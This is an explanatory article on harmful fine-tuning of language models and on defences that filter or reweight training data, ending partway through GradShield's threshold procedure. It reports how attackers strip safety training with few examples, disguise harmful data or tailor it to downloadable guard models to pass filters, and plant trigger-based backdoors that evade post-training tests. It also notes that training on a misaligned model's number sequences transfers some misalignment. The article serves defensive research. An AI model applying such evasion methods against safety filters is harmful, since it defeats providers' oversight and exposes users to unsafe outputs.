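# Defences that run during fine-tuning: filtering and reweighting harmful examples, and their limits against adaptive attackers

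## How fine-tuning on customer data can undo a model's safety training

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained language model to one job or style of answer, usually with a small set of examples. Several companies sell it as a service in which the customer uploads examples, the company trains its model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet. This training can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Ten harmful examples have been enough to do this, and harmless data sometimes has a similar but milder effect. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer meant any harm. A provider can work against it during training by removing suspect examples, giving them less weight, or limiting how much they can change the model.

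### What the training changes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text. They then give it safety training, using example answers and ratings of answers, until it refuses harmful requests such as those for help with fraud.

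Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the provider computes a loss, which measures how improbable the model currently finds that answer:

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the model already gives every token a probability near 1, the loss is near 0. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell$, has one entry per parameter and shows how the loss would change if that parameter grew a little. A small step against the gradient makes the answer more probable. Providers take these steps on a batch of $B$ examples at a time:

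$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, write nearly the same update but split the sum into a benign part and a harmful part. The weakness is that the formula treats both parts the same way, so it does not distinguish a worked maths problem from instructions for a crime. Defences that run during fine-tuning all change some part of this update: which examples enter the sum, the factor in front of each gradient, which tokens count towards the loss, or how far $\theta$ may move.

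Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Many services, and most of the experiments discussed below, instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged. For each large matrix, LoRA trains what *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes as two small matrices and adds their product to the large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers to train, under 1%. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, and full fine-tuning for its higher potential quality. Even an adapter this small can do a lot of damage to a model's safety.

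### Who controls what in a fine-tuning service

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is typical. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 prompts with desired answers, picks a base model, and gets back an identifier for the trained model. OpenAI keeps the weights. Microsoft also does not let customers download models they fine-tune through its serverless service.

Nearly all work on defences uses this division of control as its threat model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the usual version. The customer chooses only the data. The provider runs the training, picks the settings, and may filter or alter the customer's data. The provider also has an alignment dataset of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and some defences need a second dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers. For a test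 of such a defence to be meaningful, the second dataset must not overlap with the attacker's data.

The customer may be careless or hostile. A company that trains on its own chat logs may never notice the abuse in them, and Huang and colleagues think this is the more common case. The hostile customer they describe wants to frame the provider, which would struggle to deny responsibility for a harmful answer sent from its own servers. That motive is slightly unusual, and a more obvious one is to get help that the ordinary model refuses to give.

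According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google and Microsoft document their own fine-tuning services. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, instead has customers write the training script themselves and lets them supply their own loss function. This gives customers control of the training loop, which is the part these defences modify.

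The same limit applies with more force to anyone who has the weights. Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and organisations can fine-tune open-weight models on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Filtering and reweighting can protect a hosted service, but someone who has the weights and wants an unsafe model will train without these defences. Microsoft (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers, and needed only a single prompt to remove the safety behaviour from 15 open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and several of the Ministral 3 family.

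### How little data it takes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) made the problem widely known. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

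Ten openly harmful examples, repeated for five epochs, raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 US cents. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five gradient steps, and reached 80.3% with 50 examples. The harmful examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the models had generalized well beyond the examples they were trained on.

Two further results matter more for designing a defence. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, which none of the moderation tools they tried flagged. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, with no attacker involved. One epoch of Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%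 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised it somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1% respectively. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety on Alpaca worse, so the damage depends partly on settings that the provider controls. A filter that looks for harmful text has nothing to find in such data, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) starts from this difficulty.

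OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo's shutdown for 23 October 2026, but other models remain vulnerable. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, used commercial fine-tuning services to remove the safeguards of hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples each, and the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 91–100% to 0–6%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, complied with more than 70% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning with ten harmful examples.

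A few harmful examples can change a model's behaviour well beyond those examples. Huang and colleagues measured two losses in Llama-2-7B as the share of harmful training data changed and as training progressed. The loss on the alignment dataset rose with the harmful share, meaning that the safe answers from safety training became less probable. The loss on harmful answers fell, even for answers that were not in the training data. Accuracy on the customer's ordinary task hardly changed, so a customer or provider who checks only accuracy would think the fine-tuning had succeeded.

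Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the original model's internal activations. When applied to the damaged model, it could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, often almost as well as before the attack. This ability seems to come from the initial training on text rather than from safety training, because versions of the models that had never had safety training separated the two kinds of prompt nearly as well. The attack had broken the step from telling the prompts apart to refusing the harmful ones, and refusal came back when the researchers copied the original model's internal state into the damaged model at a suitable layer.

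### Before, during and after

Researchers sort defences by when the provider applies them. Some work before the customer's data arrives, as part of safety training. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training and teaches the model to give safe answers in spite of the disturbance. Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalises the model for how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers. The provider pays for such a defence once and reuses it for every customer. The drawback, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that the protection is then fixed, and may not hold up if a later job runs for many steps or at a high learning rate. (Huang and colleagues also list an even earlier option, taking harmful material out of the text that the model first learns from.)

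Other defences try to repair the model after the customer's training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026) describes a patch for fine-tuned open-weight models that needs no further training. Repeating all of the safety training after each job would cost too much to do for every customer, and it may damage the skill the customer paid for. The provider can also test the finished model and withhold it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks each new model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any one of them. Microsoft checks both the training data and the finished model on its Azure service. Such tests can miss a backdoor, which is unsafe behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5 Turbo model with a backdoor, and its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain prompts and 63.3%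 with the trigger.

The provider can also defend the model during fine-tuning, when it has the customer's data and can still decide what the model learns from it. The simplest defence is to add safe examples to that data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, but this was still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Most later methods try to close that gap by treating some of the customer's examples differently from others. They have to do this for every fine-tuning job, so the computation they add is a bigger concern than it is for Vaccine or Booster.

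### How researchers measure a defence

A defence has to keep the model safe without ruining its performance on the customer's task, so the experiments report at least one measure of each. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe. Some papers instead give an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. Lower is better for both. Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the trained model's score on the customer's task, and higher is better.

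These measures do not always agree. Lee and colleagues found that a check for explicit refusals and a safety classifier disagreed on roughly a tenth of all answers to harmful prompts, mostly because the model had written something harmless without explicitly refusing. The classifiers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that the classifier used to compute most harmful scores misses 7.71% of harmful data and flags 3.64% of harmless data, so a difference of a point or two between two low scores means little.

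The usual test imitates a customer whose data for an ordinary task includes some harmful examples. The task is often SST2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Researchers replace a share $p$ of the examples, called the harmful ratio, with harmful ones from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and answers with safety labels. The model is very often the base version of Llama-2-7B, which lacks Meta's safety training. The researchers do the safety training themselves, in some cases with only 1,000 examples. This lets them test defences like Vaccine, but their safety training is much less thorough than a commercial developer's.

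In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs, with a batch size of 10. With a harmful-data ratio of $p$ = 0.1 and no defence, the harmful score was 33.7 and accuracy on SST2 was 93.12%.

| Training | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
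| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Vaccine helps only a little here once a tenth of the data is harmful. Booster does far better, but its score still reaches 77.2 when half the data is harmful ($p$ = 0.5). The size of the dataset also matters. With $p$ held at 0.1, Booster's score worsened from 3.8 to 33.6 as the dataset grew from 500 examples to 2,000, presumably because 200 harmful examples do more damage than 50, however many harmless ones are mixed in.

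The harmful score without a defence varies just as much. At the same ratio, it is 14.8 when the task is GSM8K, and 64.3 when the task is SST2 and the model is Gemma2-9B. A harmful score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the undefended score from the same experiment, and comparisons across papers are unreliable.

These models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Llama-2-7B came out in 2023 and has 7 billion parameters, while the leading hosted models are far larger and more capable. Outside researchers cannot change a commercial service's training algorithm, so they test on open-weight models that fit on the machines they have. It is mostly a guess whether a defence that works on Llama-2-7B would work on a current hosted model.

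### What the attacker knows

The usual test takes harmful examples unaltered from BeaverTails. This is a static attack, meaning that the researchers fix it in advance and don't tailor it to the defence. It is a fair model of a careless customer. An adaptive attacker knows something about the defence and chooses data to defeat it. Qi and colleagues expected deliberate attackers to do this, and predicted that as screening improved, attackers would design data to get past it. Some years earlier, defences for image classifiers that had looked sound failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Even so, nearly all the defences that Huang and colleagues tabulate had been tested only against "vanilla" attacks, which use unmodified harmful or benign data.

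Lee and colleagues tested a defence on Llama-3.1-8B in which the provider freezes the model's lower layers during fine-tuning. When 5% of the training data was harmful, as might happen by accident, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused 8% to 14%. A deliberate attacker can exploit this without knowing how the defence works, because the customer decides how much of the data is harmful.

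So even an attacker who knows nothing about the defence has some chance of evading it by varying the amount and kind of data they upload. An attacker who knows the method, for instance that the provider drops examples with an unusually high loss, can look for harmful data that such a rule would tend to miss. An attacker who also has the exact scoring model is in the strongest position, because they can check every example privately before uploading anything. Attackers may be able to get that model, since some providers screen data with a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and several widely used guard models are free to download.

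## Removing examples that a content classifier marks as harmful

The simplest defence is to find harmful examples with a classifier and delete them before training starts. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and other large providers adopted this screening after the first attacks on fine-tuning services, and undisguised harmful data has been much less effective there since. The training algorithm stays the same, and the classifier processes each example only once, however many epochs follow.

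### How the filter decides

A guard model is usually a language model that has had further training on text with safety labels. The provider feeds it the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ from one of the customer's examples, and it predicts the next token in the ordinary way, except that the token is a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". The provider can simply act on the verdict, or use the probability of "unsafe" as a score $g(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. In that case it sets a threshold $\tau$ and trains only on the examples that score no higher:

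$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{kept}} = \{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{D} : g(x_i,y_i)\le\tau\}$$

In the training update, this amounts to multiplying the gradient of every dropped example by 0 and every other gradient by 1.

Instead of a guard model, the provider can use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The provider puts each example into a prompt, asks whether training on it would be harmful, and drops the example if the answer is yes. A judge needs no special training, and the provider can change the filtering policy by rewriting the prompt.

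Either kind of filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a harmful example that stays in the data, where it can still damage the model's safety. A false positive is a benign example that the filter removes, which makes the customer's model somewhat less accurate. Lowering $\tau$ reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and the filter catches 62% of the harmful ones while wrongly dropping 5% of the benign ones. It removes 62 harmful examples and 45 benign ones. Of the 893 that remain, 38 are harmful, or about 4.3%.

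Having 4.3% harmful data is still a lot. In the SST2 experiments by Hu and colleagues, the undefended harmful score was 33.7 with 10% harmful data and 21.9 with 5%, so it would probably be a little under 21.9 with 4.3%. The filter would have removed 62% of the harmful examples but rather less than 62% of the damage, because the first 50 harmful examples in this experiment did more harm than the next 50.

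The filter's false positives affect every customer, though they seem minor by comparison. Someone who uploads 1,000 harmless examples would lose 50 of them and get nothing in return. Most customers presumably upload only harmless data, so a provider has a strong commercial reason to set the threshold high, even though this lets more harmful data through.

### What one guard model caught

The 62% in that example comes from a measurement in *Virus* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers screened fine-tuning data with Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, and then trained a Llama-3-8B model that they had safety-trained themselves. Their standard dataset had 500 examples: 450 maths problems from GSM8K and 50 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Llama Guard 2 passed all of the maths problems and 19 of the 50 harmful examples (38%).

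The harmful score after training was 55.8 without the filter, 17.6 with it, and 4.1 when the model was trained on maths alone. The filter therefore removed about three quarters of the added harm, which is better than the SST2 figures would suggest. But 17.6 is still more than four times the score for clean data, and the people who supplied those 50 examples had not tried to hide anything.

The researchers then varied the size of the dataset, with the harmful share before filtering fixed at 10%:

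| Examples uploaded | 100 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, maths only | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Harmful score, 10% harmful, after filtering | 3.1 | 5.6 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 31.8 |

If the filter misses 38% of harmful examples each time, about 4 remain in the smallest dataset and about 38 in the largest. The filter looks like a complete solution at 100 examples but a weak one at 1,000, so the catch rate alone is a poor guide to how safe the trained model will be. The customer can also compensate for the filter by uploading more harmful examples. To get 100 past a filter that catches 62%, they need to upload about 263.

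Raising the harmful share has a similar effect. With 500 examples, the score after filtering was 3.2 when 1% of the upload was harmful, no worse than with clean data, and 26.2 when 20% was harmful. This suggests that a guard model of this quality protects well against a careless customer who uploads a few harmful examples, but much less well against one who uploads many.

Llama Guard 2 made no false positives here, but school maths is very easy to recognise as harmless. Data for training a hospital's, law firm's or police force's model would be a harder test. Accuracy on GSM8K was 29.0% after training on the filtered data and 32.0% after training on maths alone. The filter removed none of the maths, so false positives can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that the harmful data the filter missed interfered slightly with learning the task.

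### Judges, and a filter that uses the model's own activations

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) tested a language-model judge and proposed an alternative called SAFT. As customer data, they used 3,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails, 10% to 30% of which were labelled harmful. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, for four epochs with LoRA.

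With 10% harmful data, filtering with the judge did not lower the harmful score, which was 35.2 with or without it. The judge was worse at detecting harmful examples than random selection. When the researchers repeated the test with Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model from 2023, the judge rejected most of the dataset, so they didn't train on what was left. The judges seem to have been the same 7-billion-parameter models that were to be fine-tuned. A current model would almost certainly be a far better judge, so this result is mainly a reason not to use a small one.

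SAFT starts from the idea that a model's internal activations may separate harmful text from harmless text even when its answers to direct questions do not. It works as follows. The provider runs each example through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the point where the answer begins. This gives a vector $z_i$ of several thousand numbers for each example. The provider subtracts the average vector, so that the dataset is centred on zero, and then finds the direction $v_1$ along which the examples are most spread out:

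$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle z_i, v\rangle^2, \qquad s_i = \langle z_i, v_1\rangle^2$$

The product $\langle z_i, v_1\rangle$ is the position of example $i$ along that direction, and the score $s_i$ is the square of that position. An example 3 units from the centre on either side scores 9, and an example 0.5 units away scores 0.25. SAFT drops every example whose score exceeds a threshold.

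The method relies on the assumption that harmful examples lie further from the centre than benign ones and so largely determine the direction of greatest spread, because the calculation itself uses no information about harm. This assumption is plausible when the customer's benign data is fairly uniform. If the data covered two languages or two unrelated tasks, the direction of greatest spread might separate those instead. SAFT also needs 100 labelled examples, which the provider uses to choose the threshold and the number of directions (the method can average the scores over several).

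Using a single direction worked best, and layers near the middle of the network separated the examples better than early ones. The separation was still modest. With 30% harmful data, a randomly chosen harmful example outscored a randomly chosen benign one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. SAFT removed 982 of the 3,000 examples, of which 530 (54%) were harmful and 452 were benign. It caught 59% of the harmful examples, and the remaining 370 made up 18% of the data it kept.

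The harmful score fell anyway:

| Filter | 10% harmful | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Language-model judge | 35.2 | 34.9 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Random removal | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

The row for random removal is a control that drops as many examples as SAFT does. This alone lowers the score by two or three points, presumably because the model trains for fewer steps. The rest of SAFT's improvement, five points at 10% harmful data and about eight at 30%, comes from which examples it removes. The benefit was largest for political controversy and for terrorism and organised crime, where the score fell by nearly half, and smallest for violations of privacy.

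Choi and colleagues also varied the threshold. Discarding more than half of the data lowered the score to 26.3 and barely changed how closely the model's answers to harmless questions matched the reference answers. So a provider can't make a model much safer by making SAFT stricter.

SAFT still helped, though less, when the training data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and the 100 labelled examples still came from BeaverTails. The harmful score was 14.8 with SAFT, 16.3 with random removal and 18.7 with no filter, so more than half of the improvement came from training on less data.

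Hu and colleagues later reported results for both filters on SST2. With 10% harmful data, the judge had a harmful score of 35.2 and an accuracy of 90.0%, while SAFT had a harmful score of 27.6 and an accuracy of 91.3%. Undefended training had an accuracy of 93.1%. They attribute the high harmful scores to false negatives and the lower accuracy to false positives. By these figures, the judge is slightly worse than no defence, which had a harmful score of 33.7 in their own experiments. But the filters' harmful scores exactly match those of Choi and colleagues, at both 10% and 30% harmful data, even though Choi and colleagues used a different dataset and a different version of Llama-2. The filters' scores are therefore probably not comparable with the undefended score. The accuracy figures do fit the explanation about false positives, and suggest that filtering lowers the accuracy of the customer's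 model by two or three percentage points.

### Data that the classifiers miss

All of these tests use obviously harmful examples. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes how attacks changed once providers began to filter. Some researchers disguised harmful data so that it would pass the filter. Others looked for benign data that weakens safety unusually strongly, since most benign data does less damage than openly harmful data.

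Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, assembled eight attack datasets from earlier work. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on each one and confirmed that every attack made the model give harmful answers, in some cases only when the prompt contained the right trigger or encoding. OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels text by type of harm, flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The researchers had deliberately chosen attacks in which each example looks harmless by itself, so this result doesn't estimate how often the tool misses harmful text in general. But a provider who relied on the tool would have accepted most of these datasets in full.

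One of the two datasets with the most flagged examples mixes 10 adversarial examples with 990 from HelpSteer, Nvidia's public collection of ordinary prompts and answers. The tool flagged none of the 10 adversarial examples, but it flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage on the question of what death is. If it flagged the 990 at the same rate, a filter based on it would remove about 106 ordinary examples and keep all 10 adversarial ones, raising the adversarial share slightly, from 1.0% to 1.1%.

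A classifier can also miss harmful text when the same example contains useful text. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful examples to two guard models, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 8B and Google's ShieldGemma 9B, and measured the block rate, the share of examples that each model marks as unsafe. When they placed the same harmful content inside maths examples, the block rate fell substantially for both guard models, on harmful examples from two datasets. Models trained on such mixed examples became unsafe.

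This is probably because the guard model assigns one label to the whole example, most of which is now harmless. A provider could split long examples and score each piece. That would probably help, but the provider would also have to decide what to do with the useful part of an example that mixes harmful and harmless content.

Llama Guard 2 was harder to fool in this way. When Huang and colleagues combined harmful and benign content in one example, the share that passed rose only from 38% to 44%. They used a different guard model and arranged the content differently from An and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other. An and colleagues also call their method a stress test, not a way past every detector. All three guard models date from 2024, and newer ones may well catch more.

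An attacker with a copy of the guard model can do much better than this. When Huang and colleagues tailored harmful data to Llama Guard 2, all of it passed, and at a harmful ratio of 0.1 the harmful score was 31.3 instead of 17.6.

### Harm in the text and harm in the training

Better classifiers would fix some of these failures but not all of them. A given guard model's verdict depends only on the text of an example, while the example's effect on the customer's model also depends on that model's current parameters, the rest of the dataset and the training settings. Filtering works as well as it does because text that looks harmful often has harmful effects in training. But a filter can still remove examples that would have taught the model little and miss harmless-looking ones that do real damage.

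Choi and colleagues knew the label of every example, so they could simulate a perfect filter by training a model only on the examples labelled "benign". When 30% of the original upload was harmful, this model's harmful score was 32.0, compared with 40.9 with no filter. Removing every example labelled harmful therefore reduced the score by less than a quarter. Meta's chat models rarely comply with harmful requests before fine-tuning, so most of the remaining score probably came from training on the supposedly benign examples.

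SAFT scored 29.6, slightly better than the perfect filter, even though it left 370 harmful examples in the data. Choi and colleagues conclude that some of the benign examples are bad for safety and that SAFT removes those too. A smaller dataset can't explain the result, since SAFT kept 2,018 examples and the perfect filter kept 2,100. The small difference between the two scores matters less, though, than how high both are.

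The benign examples in that experiment were BeaverTails answers labelled "safe", while in *Virus* they were maths problems, and training on those alone gave a harmful score of only 4.1. Huang and colleagues found similarly low scores for clean data on two other narrow tasks, 2.2 on SST2 and 1.3 on sorting news stories by topic. They note that this conflicts with Qi and colleagues' finding that ordinary instruction data weakens safety, and suggest that the base model, prompt format and training settings may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a filter that reads only the text would pass both kinds of data.

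Harmful data can also pass the filter more often but do less harm. In an early attempt by Huang and colleagues, all 50 altered harmful examples passed Llama Guard 2, but the harmful score was only 14.1. With unaltered harmful data, only 19 examples passed and the score was 17.6. The changes that got the data past the guard model also changed its gradient, and therefore much of what the fine-tuned model learned from it. A provider who counted the harmful examples that passed the filter would have thought the altered data far more dangerous, when it was slightly less so.

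The study by Egler and colleagues includes two datasets of insecure computer code with very similar text. Fine-tuning on one makes a model behave badly well outside programming. Fine-tuning on the other, which presents the insecure code as educational, does not have this effect. A classifier that checked only the code for security flaws would treat the two datasets alike.

The most extreme of their eight attacks trains a model only on sequences of numbers generated by a misaligned model. The trained model picks up some of the misalignment, although this may work only if the two models share an architecture. If so, the same file could harm one customer's model but not another's. The numbers themselves contain nothing that a content classifier could detect.

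## Removing examples by their predicted effect on safety

A filter can also score each example by how training on it would affect the model's safety. The provider estimates that effect from the model's gradients or internal activations, deletes the examples with the worst scores, and trains on the rest as usual. In principle, this catches benign-looking data that a content classifier would pass.

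### Benign examples that do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that weaken safety most. They removed openly harmful examples and refusals by keyword, ranked the rest by similarity to ten harmful examples, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100.

After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model fulfilled 13.0% of 520 harmful requests. With the 100 top-ranked examples, it fulfilled 71.0% when the ranking compared activations and 66.5% when it compared gradients. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a similar rate, 65.8%. On Dolly, the gradient ranking led to a higher rate than the activation ranking (53.3% against 31.8%, with 8.2% for random examples).

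Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or maths problems. Training on random maths examples from Alpaca gave 56.3%, and training on random lists gave 39.4%. The researchers suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so training on answers that open with a list number or a calculation may make the model less likely to open with an apology. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems gave 41.0%, which conflicts with the low harmful scores Huang and colleagues found for training on maths alone.

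The gradient ranking relies on a simple approximation. If the provider takes one training step on an example $d$, moving the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the loss on another example $d'$ falls by roughly

$$\ell_\theta(d') - \ell_{\theta'}(d') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell_\theta(d),\, \nabla\ell_\theta(d')\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. When $d'$ is a harmful answer, a large positive value means that training on $d$ makes that answer more probable.

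Ranking by this quantity alone failed. The 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores should have been the safest, but they gave a success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 with the highest. The ranking worked once He and colleagues also subtracted each example's similarity to safe answers to the same ten prompts:

$$s(d) = \langle \nabla\ell(d),\, \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle \nabla\ell(d),\, \bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

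Here $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the harmful and safe answers. With this two-sided score, the top 100 examples gave 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%. Presumably some examples make every kind of answer to those prompts more probable, including refusals, and the subtraction cancels this effect.

### GradShield's score

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, turn this kind of score into a complete defence for a fine-tuning service. (This is Zhanhao Hu, not the Hu of the SST2 experiments.) They define an example's harmfulness by leaving it out. Let $\theta_{\text{all}}$ be the parameters after training on all of the customer's data, and $\theta_{\setminus d}$ the parameters after training on everything except $d$. Then

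$$h^*(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta_{\setminus d})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta_{\text{all}})\big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. If the model refuses 80% of harmful prompts after training on all the examples and 83% after training without $d$, then $h^*(d)$ is 0.03. Measuring $h^*(d)$ directly for 1,100 examples would take at least 1,101 fine-tuning runs, so GradShield approximates it.

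Suppose that safety is a smooth function $S(\theta)$ of the parameters. A training step on $d$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,g(\nabla\ell_\theta(d))$, where $g$ is whatever adjustment the training algorithm makes to the gradient before using it. For a small step, the change in safety is the dot product of this movement with the gradient of $S$:

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\langle g(\nabla\ell_\theta(d)),\, \nabla S(\theta)\rangle$$

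Leaving $d$ out avoids this change, so the sign flips in $h^*(d)$. It also means that every later step starts from slightly different parameters, off by an amount of order $\eta$. Each later step then changes $S$ by an amount that differs by order $\eta^2$. With $n$ training steps, these differences add up to at most order $n\eta^2$:

$$h^*(d) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle g(\nabla\ell_\theta(d)),\, \nabla S(\theta)\rangle\big] + O(n\eta^2)$$

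The average now runs over all the parameter values the model passes through during training. The error relative to the main term is of order $n\eta$, which is about 0.04 in the main experiments (roughly 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001). The actual error could be much larger, because this estimate leaves out a constant factor that could be large. The approximation also gets worse as training gets longer.

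Computing that average would still be expensive, so GradShield evaluates the dot product only once, on the original model $\theta_0$ and with a single harmful test prompt:

$$h(d) = \langle g(\nabla\ell_{\theta_0}(d)),\, \nabla S(\theta_0)\rangle$$

Imagine a model with two parameters and a safety gradient of (1, 0), so safety rises when the first parameter grows and doesn't depend on the second. Assume that $g$ leaves gradients unchanged.

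One example has the loss gradient (2, 1), so its score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. Training moves the parameters against the loss gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 they change by (−0.2, −0.1). The fall in the first parameter lowers safety by 0.2.

Another example has loss gradient (−0.1, 3) and scores −0.1. Training on it changes the parameters by (0.01, −0.3), which raises safety by 0.01. This example changes the model more than the other does, but almost all of the change is in a direction that doesn't affect safety. GradShield would remove the example that scores 2 and keep the one that scores −0.1.

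### Two words that stand in for safety

The usual safety measures, such as the attack success rate, have no gradient, because they count answers as either safe or unsafe. GradShield therefore needs a smooth substitute. It uses the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, for two possible first tokens of the answer to a harmful prompt:

$$S = \text{logit}(\text{I}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sure})$$

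"I" typically begins a refusal and "Sure" begins compliance. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.01, $S$ is about 4.5.

Some evidence supports this choice of words. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most probable first token for every harmful test prompt on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of them on Qwen2.5-7B. When Hu and colleagues trained the models on harmful data, "Sure" replaced "I" within about 10 to 25 steps, and the substitute score began to fall when the attack success rate began to rise. A single test prompt also seems to be enough, since scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine others across 500 training examples.

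GradShield's score is mathematically very close to the two-sided score of He and colleagues, which is the dot product of an example's gradient with the gradient of (loss on harmful answers − loss on safe answers). GradShield replaces the harmful answers with the single token "Sure" and the safe ones with "I". The main differences are that GradShield needs no collection of harmful answers and has a procedure for deciding how much to remove.

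### Choosing the threshold

A provider doesn't know in advance how much of a customer's data is harmful, so a fixed threshold would suit some datasets and not others. GradShield searches for one as follows:

1. The provider trains the model on all of the data and tests its safety. If it passes, the customer gets this model and no filtering takes place.
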